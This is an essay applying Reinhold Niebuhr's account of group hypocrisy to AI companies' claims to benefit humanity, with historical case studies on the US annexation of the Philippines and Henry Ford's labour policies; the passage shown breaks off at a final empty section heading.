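# Group Hypocrisy and AI Companies' Claims to Benefit All of Humanity

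## How Niebuhr explains powerful groups' claims to serve everyone

Group hypocrisy occurs when a group presents its own interest as a universal good, whether or not its members know they are doing so. The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) gave the best-known account of it in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), which dealt with nations and social classes. Niebuhr thought that powerful groups regularly do this and usually fool themselves as well as others. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make some of the largest claims to serve everyone.

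### Three mission claims

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Our structure* states its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", though the company has worded it differently at other times. Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group, has outside shareholders, including Microsoft, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board.

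Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, states that the purpose in the company's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The share sale, in November 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI" when it announced a new trustee, and the first staff value in its *Making AI systems you can rely on* is "Act for the global good".

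Google formed the laboratory Google DeepMind by merging DeepMind, which started in 2010, with its own Google Brain team. The headline sentence in Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* is "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Google DeepMind also says, in its general description of itself, that it is working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone".

A mission claim is a statement that a company exists to benefit humanity. All three organisations are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, although Google DeepMind is a division of a larger company.

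OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. Suppose that Twitter's directors in 2022 had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. They would still have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing his offer, because Twitter was an ordinary corporation and the offer was far above what their advisers said the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered something besides the price.

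Anthropic's directors have wide discretion. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the charter, but nobody has specified how much weight each gets. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, lets only stockholders with a sizeable holding sue over the balance, so humanity at large has no standing. Google DeepMind's mission claim lacks even this legal backing, because its parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation. Google put its old motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but as Ortutay notes, those words had no legal force either.

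### Niebuhr and Christian realism

When Niebuhr became pastor of a Detroit parish in 1915, he expected, as many liberal Protestants then did, that social justice would grow out of more love between people. His experience there changed his mind. According to EBSCO's *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, the city's industrialists were no less moral in their personal relations than the average labourer. But they worked in a competitive market, where nobody could apply the teachings of Jesus directly to prices, profits and wages. Niebuhr concluded that the trouble lay more in social structure than in personal ethics, though he did attack one industrialist, Henry Ford, by name. He moved to Union Theological Seminary in New York in 1928 and published *Moral Man* four years later.

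Niebuhr came to lead Christian realism, a school of thought whose members expect self-interest to persist in all human conduct, most stubbornly in groups. According to Religion Online's *The Making of a Christian Realist*, he held that collective egoism, a group's pursuit of its own interest, is harder to overcome than the selfishness of a single person, whether the group is a class, a race or a nation. He thought groups pursue their interests with less restraint than their individual members do. This view set him against both the Protestant social gospel movement, which hoped that society would improve as people became more benevolent, and Marxists, who hoped that it would improve once the workers had won.

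*Moral Man* offers several reasons why groups pursue their interests with less restraint than their members do as individuals. Sympathy depends on contact, and citizens rarely meet the foreigners whom their government's decisions hurt. Decent conduct also depends on self-criticism, and groups are bad at it, because criticism from inside looks like disunity and the critic looks like a traitor. The most original reason is that a citizen who makes sacrifices for his country is acting unselfishly, but his country can use those sacrifices for any purpose. In Niebuhr's phrase, "the unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations". Because the soldier knows that he gains nothing from the war, he finds it hard to notice that somebody else might.

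Niebuhr later thought he had drawn the contrast between individuals and groups too sharply. In *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), he passed on a young friend's suggestion that *Moral Man and Immoral Society* would have been better titled *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Immoral Communities*. This makes the difference one of degree, but his argument about hypocrisy still holds because it depends on how groups keep their members' loyalty, not on individuals being good.

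### How an interest becomes a universal good

Niebuhr begins the argument in his fourth chapter, on the morality of nations. "Perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of a nation is its hypocrisy", he writes, and he sets out to explain why nations pretend to be moral when people expect little morality of them and they could simply take what they want.

Niebuhr begins with two claims that a nation makes on a citizen's loyalty. The first is that it is *his* nation, with his language, his neighbours and the place where his family lives. This claim appeals to the emotions and hardly needs an argument. The second is that the nation stands for something good for everybody, such as liberty, civilisation or the true religion. This claim appeals to the mind, because a person who has learned to think morally at all finds it hard to call something right merely because his own side profits from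 it.

In peacetime, citizens can fairly easily believe both that their nation is particularly their own and that it represents mankind, because nothing tests the two claims. In a war, they feel the reality of their nation most vividly and will give most for it. But their nation is also most obviously one party among several then, fighting for its own territory, trade or prestige against people who say similar things about themselves. This makes it very hard to believe both claims at once.

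Niebuhr observes that nations deal with the conflict between their own interests and the general good by declaring their own aims to be universal. They say that the war is for civilisation and that all humanity has a stake in the result. To the simple patriot, he says, the nation is "not a society but Society". If a nation admitted that it was fighting for itself, it would lose the devotion of everyone who needs a moral reason to fight. If it actually put the general good first, it might have to give up what it was fighting for.

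Niebuhr calls this dishonesty, and he thinks it is politically necessary because a nation cannot otherwise get the full benefit of both loyalties. He still finds something to welcome in it. Earlier conquerors often felt no need to make excuses. When a modern government feels that need, moral reasoning has gained some influence over it, though the fact that governments find excuses so easily suggests that the influence is weak.

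Niebuhr explains why powerful groups would claim to serve everyone whether or not the claim is true, and why the people who make it would examine it so little. His argument allows for the claim to be true. A country may fight for its own trade routes and also against a tyranny that threatens its neighbours.

### Three audiences

Niebuhr says that observers can seldom be sure whether a moral pretense is meant to deceive outsiders or the person making it. When he discusses nations, he has three audiences in mind.

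The obvious audience for a nation's claim to serve everyone is outsiders, such as rivals, neutral countries and the peoples it means to rule. They resist less if they believe the nation's aims are good for them too. The nation's own members are a more important audience for Niebuhr's purposes, because the government depends on them for soldiers and taxes. Ordinary citizens mostly take the claim at face value, which Niebuhr describes as a naive self-deception that nobody has planned.

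The last audience is the leaders' own conscience. Niebuhr thinks a politician often knows that he is presenting a national interest as a universal one, but may come to believe his own speeches. His main illustration is President William McKinley's account of why the United States should keep the Philippines. Educated people know that a moral value must hold for everybody to be a value at all, so they cannot devote themselves to a merely national ambition. They therefore need the ambition to be presented as universal more than their less reflective neighbours do.

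Niebuhr expects thoughtful and morally serious members to increase a group's need for hypocrisy, contrary to the common intuition that they offer some protection against it. A group full of people who would resign if they thought they were working only for money needs a theory of the general good, which a gang of thieves can do without.

Little (1993), reassessing *Moral Man* sixty years on, argues that moral language in international politics diverts attention from statesmen's real motives when they use it without self-criticism. On that reading, the fault lies in uncritical use rather than in moral language itself, so when a group claims to serve everyone, one can look at whether it ever judges itself by its own standard.

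### Why privilege needs more justification

In the fifth chapter, Niebuhr extends his argument from nations to classes. A dominant group is a nation, class or institution with more power and privilege than the people its decisions affect. Niebuhr thinks such groups are more hypocritical than others because they have more advantages to justify, not because their members are worse people.

In a society that broadly accepts the idea of equal justice, anyone who has more than others must justify it. A landowner with ten thousand acres can do so only by showing that the arrangement is good for the whole community, including those who have less. Some inequalities meet this test. For example, most people accept that a surgeon should earn more than an orderly if that is what it takes to get surgeons. But Niebuhr argues that the inequalities that actually exist are much larger than any such argument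 can support. The privileged therefore use their intelligence to invent what he calls "specious proofs" that their advantages serve everyone.

Niebuhr says the privileged most often justify their position by claiming special ability. They argue that society rewards them for a service only they can perform. This argument works only if other people can't do the job, but Niebuhr points out that the privileged mistake skills they gained through schooling and practice in giving orders for inborn gifts. They then deny everyone else the same chances and complain that everyone else lacks the skills. His examples include respectable Englishmen of the early nineteenth century who opposed schooling for the poor on the ground that it would make them unhappy and unruly.

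A second justification is moral merit. Privileged groups claim that their advantages are a reward for good character and that poverty results from idleness or drink. Niebuhr associated this argument especially with the American middle class, which had inherited a belief in diligence and thrift from the Puritans and tended to treat its wealth as evidence of its virtue.

A dominant group also appeals to order, presenting itself as the guardian of peace and anyone who challenges it as a threat to peace. Niebuhr thought this appeal very effective because people want peace and are right to want it. But every existing peace has some injustice built into it, and whoever tries to remove the injustice has to disturb the peace. Challengers therefore start at a moral disadvantage, however gentle their methods.

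Niebuhr says philanthropy combines real pity with a display of power, and that the display of power explains why powerful people are more willing to be generous than to be just. Givers decide how much to give, to whom, and for how long, and a just claim would take those decisions away from them.

Each of these justifications is sometimes correct. Some people are better at running things, disorder does hurt the weak first, and hospitals built by rich men cure the sick. An argument isn't wrong just because the privileged find it convenient. I think Niebuhr would agree, since his book defends the need for government and force. He complains that these arguments justify some privilege, but the people who use them take much more.

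### Sharing privilege and keeping power

Niebuhr extends his view of philanthropy to a more general claim: he expects dominant groups to share privilege sooner than they will share power. He uses "privilege" to mean the benefits of a position, such as income, comfort and education, and "power" to mean the ability to decide who gets them.

A group can give away a good deal of privilege and remain dominant, but once it gives away power, it depends on other people's goodwill, just as it had asked them to depend on its own. An employer who raises wages, for example, can lower them next year, but one who recognises a union can no longer set wages alone. This is why Niebuhr did not expect persuasion to bring about justice between groups. He thought that power would yield only to other power, which could be exerted through strikes and boycotts, among other means.

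Anthropic's listing illustrates the distinction. According to Ortutay, the company has promised at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These are large gifts, but the founders keep a majority of the votes. Their own company receives a single special share that, according to Anthropic, has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

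A defender of this arrangement could reasonably reply that, if the founders are sincere, their votes stop investors from pushing the company towards quicker profits, and it would be perverse to hand those votes over. The founders have also given up some control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake. The trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. But Ortutay notes that it elects only three of the seven directors on its own. The seventh, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis judges that the trust can hold the company to its mission only up to a point.

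So the pattern Niebuhr predicted is partly there, along with a real but limited concession of power. The pattern isn't unique to Anthropic, since Google's founders have long held a majority of votes in its parent company through shares with extra voting rights.

Niebuhr writes that the best one can perhaps expect of nations is that they justify their hypocrisies by "a slight measure of real international achievement", and learn to do justice to wider interests than their own while they pursue their own. He allowed that Britain, which its continental neighbours regarded as the great master of self-righteousness, might have managed this, partly because British policy contained some real humanitarian feeling.

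This standard is far lower than what mission claims promise, since in Niebuhr's view no nation ever acts purely for everyone. Niebuhr also took for granted that groups profit from their good works, so an accuser who shows only that a group profited still has to ask how much the other people benefited.

### Pride and self-deception

*Moral Man* describes the dishonesty of groups but explains little about where it comes from. Niebuhr addressed that question in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, published in two volumes in 1941 and 1943 and based on lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1939.

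Niebuhr argues that human beings are limited creatures who can see beyond their limits. They can imagine the future, including their own death, and this makes them anxious. Anxiety isn't itself a fault, and it can lead to good work. But people who do not trust God with their safety try to secure it for themselves, and this becomes what Niebuhr calls pride. Patterson's *Man the Sinner* explains the forms it takes. Pride of power is the wish to be self-sufficient and in control. It affects both people who feel secure in their position and people who want more power because they fear losing what they have. Intellectual pride is the belief that one's own knowledge is final. A thinker with this pride has found bias in everyone before him but cannot imagine that he is biased too. Moral pride is the belief that one's own standard of goodness is absolute, and spiritual pride is the further belief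 that God shares it.

Readers who do not share Niebuhr's theology can still use much of this. For instance, his observation about insecurity explains how a group with no desire to dominate may still grasp for power because its members fear what will happen if a rival gets it first.

Patterson reports Niebuhr's view that a person's inflated opinion of himself is partly ignorance, because each of us sees the world with ourselves at the center, and partly deception, because at some level we know better and would rather not. Niebuhr adds that we chiefly need to deceive ourselves, and that we try to convince others partly to quiet our own doubts. If so, a public declaration of good intentions is ambiguous evidence, because it may be propaganda or an attempt by the speaker to reassure himself.

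Self-deception here means sincerely believing a flattering account of one's motives because it is convenient. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes something close to this in the AI industry. She told Ortutay that people in the Silicon Valley bubble "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and that someone immersed in it might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. This is her impression rather than a research finding, but it fits Niebuhr's account better than the cynical view that executives privately don't believe their own claims.

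*The Nature and Destiny of Man* again describes groups as worse than individuals, calling them "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered and more ruthless". Niebuhr also finds two exaggerations in a nation's claim to serve universal values. The nation overstates its devotion to values beyond its own life, and it treats values that are good in some ways and for some people as good without qualification. An empire might make only the second exaggeration, if it were wholly sincere about spreading its civilisation but quite wrong about how much the rest of the world needed it. One can likewise ask how faithfully an AI company serves its mission. Even a company that serves it faithfully could be wrong about how good it is for humanity to build very powerful AI, and to build it soon.

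Some readers have doubted that pride deserves so much of the blame. Patterson cites the psychologist Carl Rogers, who said after thirty years of practice that his clients' main problem was that they loved themselves too little. Patterson himself thinks that Niebuhr wrote mainly about the sins of the strong and neglected the failings of people without power, such as apathy. These criticisms have force against a general theory of human nature, but less against an account of dominant groups.

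### Marx, Engels and Carr on the same theme

Before Niebuhr, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had argued that rulers mistake their own interest for everyone's. In *The German Ideology*, written in 1845–46, they claimed that the ideas of the ruling class are in every age the ruling ideas. The class that owns the factories and land also controls the means of spreading ideas, and some of its members make a living by perfecting its illusions about itself. Any class that wants to take power has to present its interest as the common interest. Marx and Engels add that this claim is partly true at first. When merchants and manufacturers rose against the aristocracy, many other people stood to gain from the aristocracy's fall. The groups' interests diverged once the new class was in power and had its own position to protect.

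That lets the theory account for change over time, which Niebuhr's version mostly does not. A claim to serve everyone can be accurate at first and later become inaccurate, even if its wording stays the same.

Niebuhr drew heavily on Marx's account of how groups disguise their own interests as everyone's, but he disagreed with Marx about who is exempt. Marxists expected the disguise to disappear with class rule, while Niebuhr expected the officials of a workers' state to behave much like other holders of power. He thought Marxists noticed the influence of interest on everyone's ideas but their own. Niebuhr's theory also applies to the people who use it. Critics of AI companies, and governments that want to control those companies, also have interests and claim to speak for humanity.

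The British historian E. H. Carr, who acknowledged his debt to Niebuhr, applied the idea to international relations in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He criticized the "harmony of interests", a doctrine from free-market economics that each person who pursues his own gain also promotes the good of the community. Carr thought the doctrine was plausible enough for a world of small traders in growing markets. Large firms and great powers kept it after those conditions had ended, because it implied that whatever helped them helped everyone. Satisfied nations preached that peace was in everyone's interest, and peace also protected what they already had. Carr wrote that privileged groups use the doctrine "in perfect sincerity".

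Carr concedes that the doctrine can become partly true when a group is so dominant that its collapse would bring down everyone else, because its interest is then, to some extent, the common one. If hospitals, banks and governments all came to run on a few companies' AI models, the public would have a strong interest in the health of those companies. This would not be evidence that the companies had served the public well while becoming so dominant.

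In their own writing, the companies come close to claiming a harmony of interests between themselves and the public. OpenAI describes its present structure as "ensuring the company's mission and commercial success advance together". Anthropic tells its staff that building safe and trustworthy systems is a collective responsibility, and adds "and the market agrees". Both statements could be right, since businesses do want AI they can rely on. But a company that becomes a public benefit corporation admits that the harmony is incomplete. Its directors must balance the public's good against shareholders' returns, which would be unnecessary if the two always moved together.

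### From nations to AI companies

Christian realists have written very little about AI companies and almost nothing about their mission claims. Niebuhr died in 1971, so applying his theory to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind extends it, and the fit is imperfect.

Some of Niebuhr's argument applies easily to AI companies, which make the same double claim. Anthropic asks its staff for the loyalty of a close community, a "high-trust, low-ego organization" in which nobody is a bystander, and does so in the name of humanity's long-run good. Competition has some of the effect that war has in Niebuhr's argument. It makes members feel most strongly that the group is theirs just when it is most plainly one of several contenders with similar missions.

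The companies' statements also contain versions of the justifications that Niebuhr listed. Google DeepMind says it is committed to acting as "responsible pioneers", which combines a claim of ability with a claim of merit. OpenAI claims to have the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry today", and presents the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company, worth about $130 billion when it restructured in October 2025, as a resource for good works. One goal in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a world in which democracies "hold the lead in AI" and use it to promote peace, which is an argument from order. Another is a world in which everyone shares AI's benefits. The distinction between privilege and power applies to that goal, because people can share in the benefits without sharing in the decisions.

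Companies also differ from nations in ways that matter here. A nation answers to no higher authority, while a company answers to courts and regulators. Citizens are mostly born into a nation and find it hard to leave, but an AI researcher can resign and be working for a competitor within weeks. That makes dissent easier, though it may also leave a company with fewer dissenters, as the doubters leave and the believers stay. Companies are also franker than nations about self-interest, since everyone knows that investors want a return. At least one of the three companies also invites checking. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword to the same report that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and promises an honest public accounting every year. Niebuhr would have wanted to know who does the accounting, which so far is mainly the company itself,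 with a closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The largest difference between the empires Niebuhr judged and AI companies may be timing. Niebuhr could look at what an empire had done, but much of what AI companies promise humanity lies in the future, and such promises are hard to disprove. For now, readers can infer very little from the wording, because a company could write the same sentence about benefiting humanity whether it is lying, has deceived itself, has sincere aims that give way under pressure, or has interests that really do overlap with the public's.

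## Two cases Niebuhr judged himself: the Philippines and Henry Ford

When Niebuhr judged the American annexation of the Philippines and the labour policies of the carmaker Henry Ford, he could compare what the McKinley administration and Ford had publicly said they were doing for other people with what they did next. He read about the Philippines three decades after the annexation, but he watched Ford from a parish in the same city.

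### One principle and two colonies

Cubans had been fighting Spanish rule since 1895, and many Americans sympathised with them. In December 1897 President McKinley told Congress that the United States could not think of annexing Cuba by force, which would be "criminal aggression" by the American "code of morality". When he asked for authority to intervene the following April, he appealed to humanity and civilisation, but also openly to "endangered American interests".

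Congress gave him the authority and added the Teller Amendment, in which the United States said it did not intend to control Cuba except to pacify it, and promised to leave the island to its people afterwards. Congress made no such promise about the Philippines, another Spanish colony with its own independence movement.

An American squadron destroyed the Spanish fleet in Manila Bay on 1 May 1898, and the Filipino leader Emilio Aguinaldo declared independence in June. In the peace treaty that December, Spain gave up Cuba and sold the Philippines to the United States for $20 million. War between American and Filipino forces broke out in February 1899 and officially lasted until 1902. By common estimates, 200,000 or more Filipino civilians died, many of them from hunger and disease.

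In the fourth chapter of *Moral Man*, Niebuhr builds his case on how differently the United States treated Cuba and the Philippines. Within a few months, the same government decided to let Cuba go, as it had promised, and to keep the Philippines, about which it had made no promise. Niebuhr takes up the question of Moorfield Storey, a Boston lawyer and prominent anti-imperialist, who asked why Cubans had a right to govern themselves that the far more numerous Filipinos lacked. McKinley had called forcible annexation morally wrong, and a moral rule that applies to Cuba ought to apply to the Philippines too.

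McKinley's defenders had some answers. Few Americans had thought about the Philippines by April 1898, so Congress was not being cunning when it left the islands out of the Teller Amendment. German warships were in Manila Bay that summer, and American officials feared that Germany or Japan would take the islands if the United States left. Cuba was ninety miles from Florida, so the American navy could keep other powers away without the United States annexing the island. These differences might justify protecting the Philippines, but it is harder to see how they justify ruling the islands against the armed resistance of people who had already declared independence.

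A Senate vote in February 1899 is better evidence than the missing promise of 1898, because by then everyone knew what was at stake. Senator Augustus Bacon of Georgia proposed that the United States promise the Filipinos independence once they had a stable government, much as Teller had done for the Cubans. The senators split 29 to 29, and Vice President Garret Hobart broke the tie against the promise. So the government had a clear chance to apply its Cuban principle to the Philippines and turned it down. The tie also makes it awkward to talk about what "America" wanted, since half the senators who voted favoured the promise.

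The Cuban half of the contrast needs qualifying too. American troops left Cuba in 1902, but only after Congress made the Cubans accept the Platt Amendment, which gave the United States the right to intervene in Cuba and to obtain naval bases there. American forces returned in 1906 and stayed until 1909. Congress kept its promise not to annex Cuba but took back much of the control it had disclaimed. The promise probably still mattered, because some Americans wanted to annex Cuba once the army was there, and the Teller Amendment gave their opponents a commitment to hold them to.

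Teller's own motives may have been mixed. Beet growers in Colorado stood to lose if Cuban sugar came in duty-free, as it would have if Cuba had become an American territory. But he supported annexing Hawaii, which also grew sugar.

### What McKinley said about his reasons

Niebuhr's main illustration of self-deception among statesmen is a story that McKinley reportedly told a group of Methodist leaders in November 1899. McKinley said he had walked the floor of the White House at night and prayed for guidance about the Philippines. He decided that giving the islands back to Spain would be cowardly, and that letting France or Germany have them would be "bad business and discreditable", because those countries were America's commercial rivals in Asia. He thought the Filipinos were unfit to govern themselves, so he concluded that the only option left was to take all the islands and "uplift and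 civilize and Christianize" the people, most of whom were already Catholic.

The story is weaker evidence of McKinley's thinking than it looks. Historians have doubted its wording because one of the visitors, James Rusling, published it in 1903, after McKinley's death, and also told a similar story about Abraham Lincoln praying before the battle of Gettysburg.

McKinley's written instructions to his peace negotiators, from September 1898, are more reliable. He wrote that the war had brought the country duties it had not sought, and he called the commercial opportunity in the Philippines "incidental", although American statesmen could not be indifferent to it. This was a working document for officials who already served him. If he had kept moral language for the public and talked plainly about trade in private, he would have had little reason to write this way. The instructions are therefore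 some evidence against the view that he was simply lying, but they don't rule it out, because presidents know that their papers may be published.

Niebuhr did not think he had to settle the matter. In *Awkward Imperialists*, an essay from 1930, he wrote that the hypocrisy found in every nation "varies between honest self-deception and conscious dishonesty". One of his examples was America's refusal to join international councils. Americans attributed this to their superior political virtue, but he thought their wealth made it possible.

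### Sugar and Philippine independence

Niebuhr also used a prediction by Nathaniel Peffer, a journalist who wrote about East Asia. Peffer expected the United States to put its own interests first if they suffered, whatever it had said about its duties. The Philippines soon provided an odd test of this, because many of the Americans whose interests were suffering wanted to let the colony go.

Congress had admitted most Philippine goods duty-free since 1909 and had removed a limit on sugar in 1913. By the early 1930s the islands were sending roughly a million tons of sugar a year to the United States, and the price had collapsed. Beet growers in the West and cane growers in Louisiana wanted a tariff on this sugar. So did American investors in Cuban plantations, who paid duty on their own sugar. Dairy farmers objected to Philippine coconut oil, which was used in margarine, and labour unions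 objected to Filipino migrants, who could enter freely as American nationals. Independence would meet all these demands by making the Philippines a foreign country, subject to tariffs and immigration limits.

Congress passed a Philippine independence act over President Herbert Hoover's veto in January 1933, soon after *Moral Man* appeared. The Philippine legislature rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept military bases there. A revised version, the Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934, set a ten-year transition, and the Philippines became independent on 4 July 1946.

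The trade terms of the 1934 act fit Peffer's prediction closely. Congress capped duty-free Philippine sugar at 850,000 long tons a year during the transition, while American goods continued to enter the Philippines without duty or limit. It also cut Filipino immigration to fifty people a year immediately, long before independence. A Congress concerned only with Filipino freedom would not have needed either provision.

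The timing supports the same conclusion. In a 1916 act, Congress promised independence once the islands had a stable government. President Woodrow Wilson told Congress in 1920 that the Filipinos had met this condition, but little happened for over a decade, until farm prices collapsed and the growers began to press for independence.

Philippine independence also had causes other than the sugar lobby. Filipino politicians had repeatedly sent missions to Washington to ask for it, and many Democrats had opposed keeping the islands since 1900. The Democrats' large gains in the elections of 1930 and 1932 would have helped the cause even without the lobby. The lobby also had opponents with interests of their own, such as American exporters and investors in the islands. They could argue that staying was a duty, as Hoover did when he warned that early independence would expose the Filipinos to economic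 and political dangers. Hoover may well have been right about the dangers. Peffer's prediction therefore explains fairly well when Congress acted and on what terms, but it explains less well why anyone had wanted independence.

### Ford's claims

Ford was a harder case for Niebuhr because he openly said that his good works were profitable. On 5 January 1914, the Ford Motor Company announced a wage of five dollars for an eight-hour day. According to EBSCO, most of the 14,000 workers at its Highland Park plant had been earning a little more than two dollars for a nine-hour day, and within ten days of the announcement Henry Ford was the best-known man in the United States.

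Ford taught that a business should aim at service and that profit would follow. In his autobiography, *My Life and Work* (1922), he denied that the five-dollar day was charity, called it an act of social justice, and said that a business that pays low wages is always insecure. The New York Sun's *Dark Side Of Ford's $5 Day* quotes him calling the five-dollar day "the greatest cost-cutting move I ever made". Ford was stating, with unusual frankness, the harmony of interests that Carr criticised.

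Roughly half of the five dollars was a share of profits, which Ford's company paid only to workers whose way of life it approved of. Inspectors from its Sociological Department visited homes and asked about drinking, savings and lodgers. At first the company excluded most women, and men under 22 who had no dependants. Niebuhr's distinction between privilege and power applies here, since Ford gave his workers much more money and took more control over their lives in return.

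Ford defended a related claim in court. In 1916 he stopped paying special dividends, saying that he wanted to employ more men and sell cheaper cars, and two minority shareholders, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, sued him. Ford testified that he wanted to do as much good as he could for everybody concerned, and incidentally to make money. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered him to pay a dividend of about $19 million, ruling that a company exists mainly for its shareholders' profit. Ford owned most of the shares himself, and the Dodges were using their dividends to build a rival car company. Withholding the money would therefore have hurt a competitor, as well as serving the public if his account was right.

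### What the five-day week did to pay

In 1926 Ford announced a five-day week, which Niebuhr attacked in print. Ford had announced much the same thing in 1922, and Teaching American History's *Henry Ford's Five Day Week* reproduces a press debate from that year. One newspaper praised him for keeping his men employed at a decent wage instead of laying some off. Another conceded that men on the six-dollar minimum would lose half a day's pay.

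Newspapers in 1926 described the new policy as five days' work for six days' pay, but Ford himself said that men would get the equivalent of six days' pay "according to merit". The Spectator (1926) reported that he also had a commercial reason, since he thought people with more free time would buy more of what he made. The magazine suspected another reason for the announcement, because Ford faced more competition than ever and car ownership was growing more slowly. An unsigned newspaper article, *Another Ford Fallacy*, reported that Ford's plants had already been working five days a week for about six months, and that only a small percentage of the men had received rises, which were slight. If so, Ford had cut production because he was selling fewer cars, and then presented the cut as a reform.

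A man on the minimum of $6 a day earned $36 for a six-day week, or $33 for the five-and-a-half-day week that many employers kept. For five days he earned $30. He would have needed $7.20 a day to keep earning $36, or $6.60 a day to keep earning $33. Slight rises for a few men could not make up either difference.

Niebuhr made this kind of comparison in "How Philanthropic Is Henry Ford?", published in the *Christian Century*, a Protestant weekly, in December 1926. He argued that readers should judge Ford by what a worker took home over a week or a year, because the famous daily rate was a poor guide to the earnings of a man who worked fewer days. His second article, "Ford's Five-Day Week Shrinks", reported the following June that even the five days were no longer secure.

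Inflation had also reduced what the daily wage could buy. Consumer prices rose by about three quarters between 1914 and 1926, so $6 in 1926 bought roughly what $3.40 had bought when Ford announced the five-dollar day. That was still much better than the two dollars and some cents of 1913, but Ford's reputation for generosity rested on a wage that had lost about a third of its value.

Some of Ford's critics conceded that the men might still come out ahead. The Spectator noted that Ford was not raising his piece rates, so the men would have to work harder to earn the same money, while he would save half a day's overheads. But it thought a free Saturday was worth the extra effort. The magazine had not asked any workers, and one with a family to feed might have disagreed.

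### The shutdown of 1927

In May 1927 Ford stopped making the Model T, and its replacement, the Model A, didn't appear until December. Niebuhr wrote about the new car in the diary he later published as *Leaves from the Notebook of a Tamed Cynic* (1929). Ford had told reporters that the car had cost him about $100 million and that he still had around $250 million in the bank. Niebuhr did what he called "a little arithmetic" and concluded that Ford's workers had lost at least $50 million in wages over the past year. He added that nobody knew how many had lost their homes or taken their children out of school. He asked whether a company with that much cash shouldn't make some provision for the men it had laid off.

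Niebuhr does not explain how he reached $50 million, but the figure is plausible. Historians often say that Ford laid off about 60,000 workers in Detroit. At $30 a week, $50 million is roughly 28 weeks' pay for each of them, about as long as the gap between the two models. The total would be lower because some men went back early or found other jobs. It would be higher if it included pay lost to short weeks before the shutdown.

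These layoffs are a better test of Ford's claim than the five-dollar day. In 1914 high wages had helped both Ford and his workers. In 1927 supporting idle men would have cost him a great deal and gained him little, because he could hire plenty of others when the plant reopened. He could have paid the whole $50 million with a fifth of his cash. Ford's conduct was ordinary, since American employers rarely paid workers they had laid off, but he had not asked the public to judge him as an ordinary employer.

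Niebuhr still held this view in old age. Time's *Theology Taking Inventory* reports that he looked back on the Ford Motor Company as a devouring god that had dehumanised its workers, and that he thought the five-dollar day was a sham because the work was irregular. His verdict calls for some caution because, as the same article explains, Detroit had pushed him towards socialism and he had a political use for the example, although the arithmetic about pay doesn't depend on his politics. The New York Review of Books points out that his attack on Ford's "moral pretensions" was also one of many he made between 1925 and 1965, and he denounced the pleasure-seeking of southern California with similar energy.

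Niebuhr did not put all the blame on Ford, either. In a 1925 diary entry, reprinted in *Reinhold Niebuhr on Christianity in Detroit*, he describes a visit to a car factory, where the heat of the foundry and the weariness of the men shocked him. He concluded that everyone who drove a car shared the responsibility, because everyone wanted cars and hardly anyone asked what the workers endured to make them.

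### Why Ford paid high wages

Economic historians have studied the five-dollar day much more closely than Niebuhr could. Before 1914, Ford's workers left so often that the company had to hire more than 50,000 men in a year to keep about 14,000. The economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers, in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1987), tested the idea that an employer may profit by paying more than the going rate, because workers with an unusually good job have a reason to stay, turn up and work hard. They found that the evidence from Ford fits this theory well. Men queued for the jobs, turnover and absence fell sharply, and both productivity and profits rose.

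Raff explained the raise differently in a paper of his own, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988). He doubted that turnover alone could account for such a large raise, since most of the jobs took little time to learn and a man who left was cheap to replace. Raff thought Ford was paying to avoid labor conflict. A small group of workers can stop an entire assembly-line plant, and radical unionists had been active in Detroit in 1913. If Raff is right, Ford paid the men well partly because they could have hurt him, which is close to Niebuhr's view that justice between groups depends on power.

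Neither explanation supports the popular story that Ford paid his men enough to buy his cars and got the money back that way. The raise came to about $800 a year for a man in steady work. Even if he had spent all of it on Fords, the company would have recovered only its profit on the cars.

The workers' gains were nevertheless real. The long queues outside the plant show that men could not easily find anything as good elsewhere. *Arbitraging a Discriminatory Labor Market* (2003), by Christopher Foote, Warren Whatley and Gavin Wright, found that Ford paid Black and white men the same for the same work, when most other employers kept Black workers out of such jobs altogether. But he put Black men disproportionately into the foundry, where the work was hot and dangerous, and they were less likely than white men to quit because they had fewer alternatives. Ford thus gave Black workers a better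 deal than they could get elsewhere, but he also profited from other employers' discrimination against them.

Niebuhr gave such benefits little weight because Ford could cut his workers' week or close the plant without asking them. This objection concerns Ford's power, so it would hold even if his motives had been perfect. Martin Luther King Jr.'s student essay *Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism* traces Niebuhr's distrust of concentrated economic power to his years in Detroit.

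### How far the evidence reaches into motive

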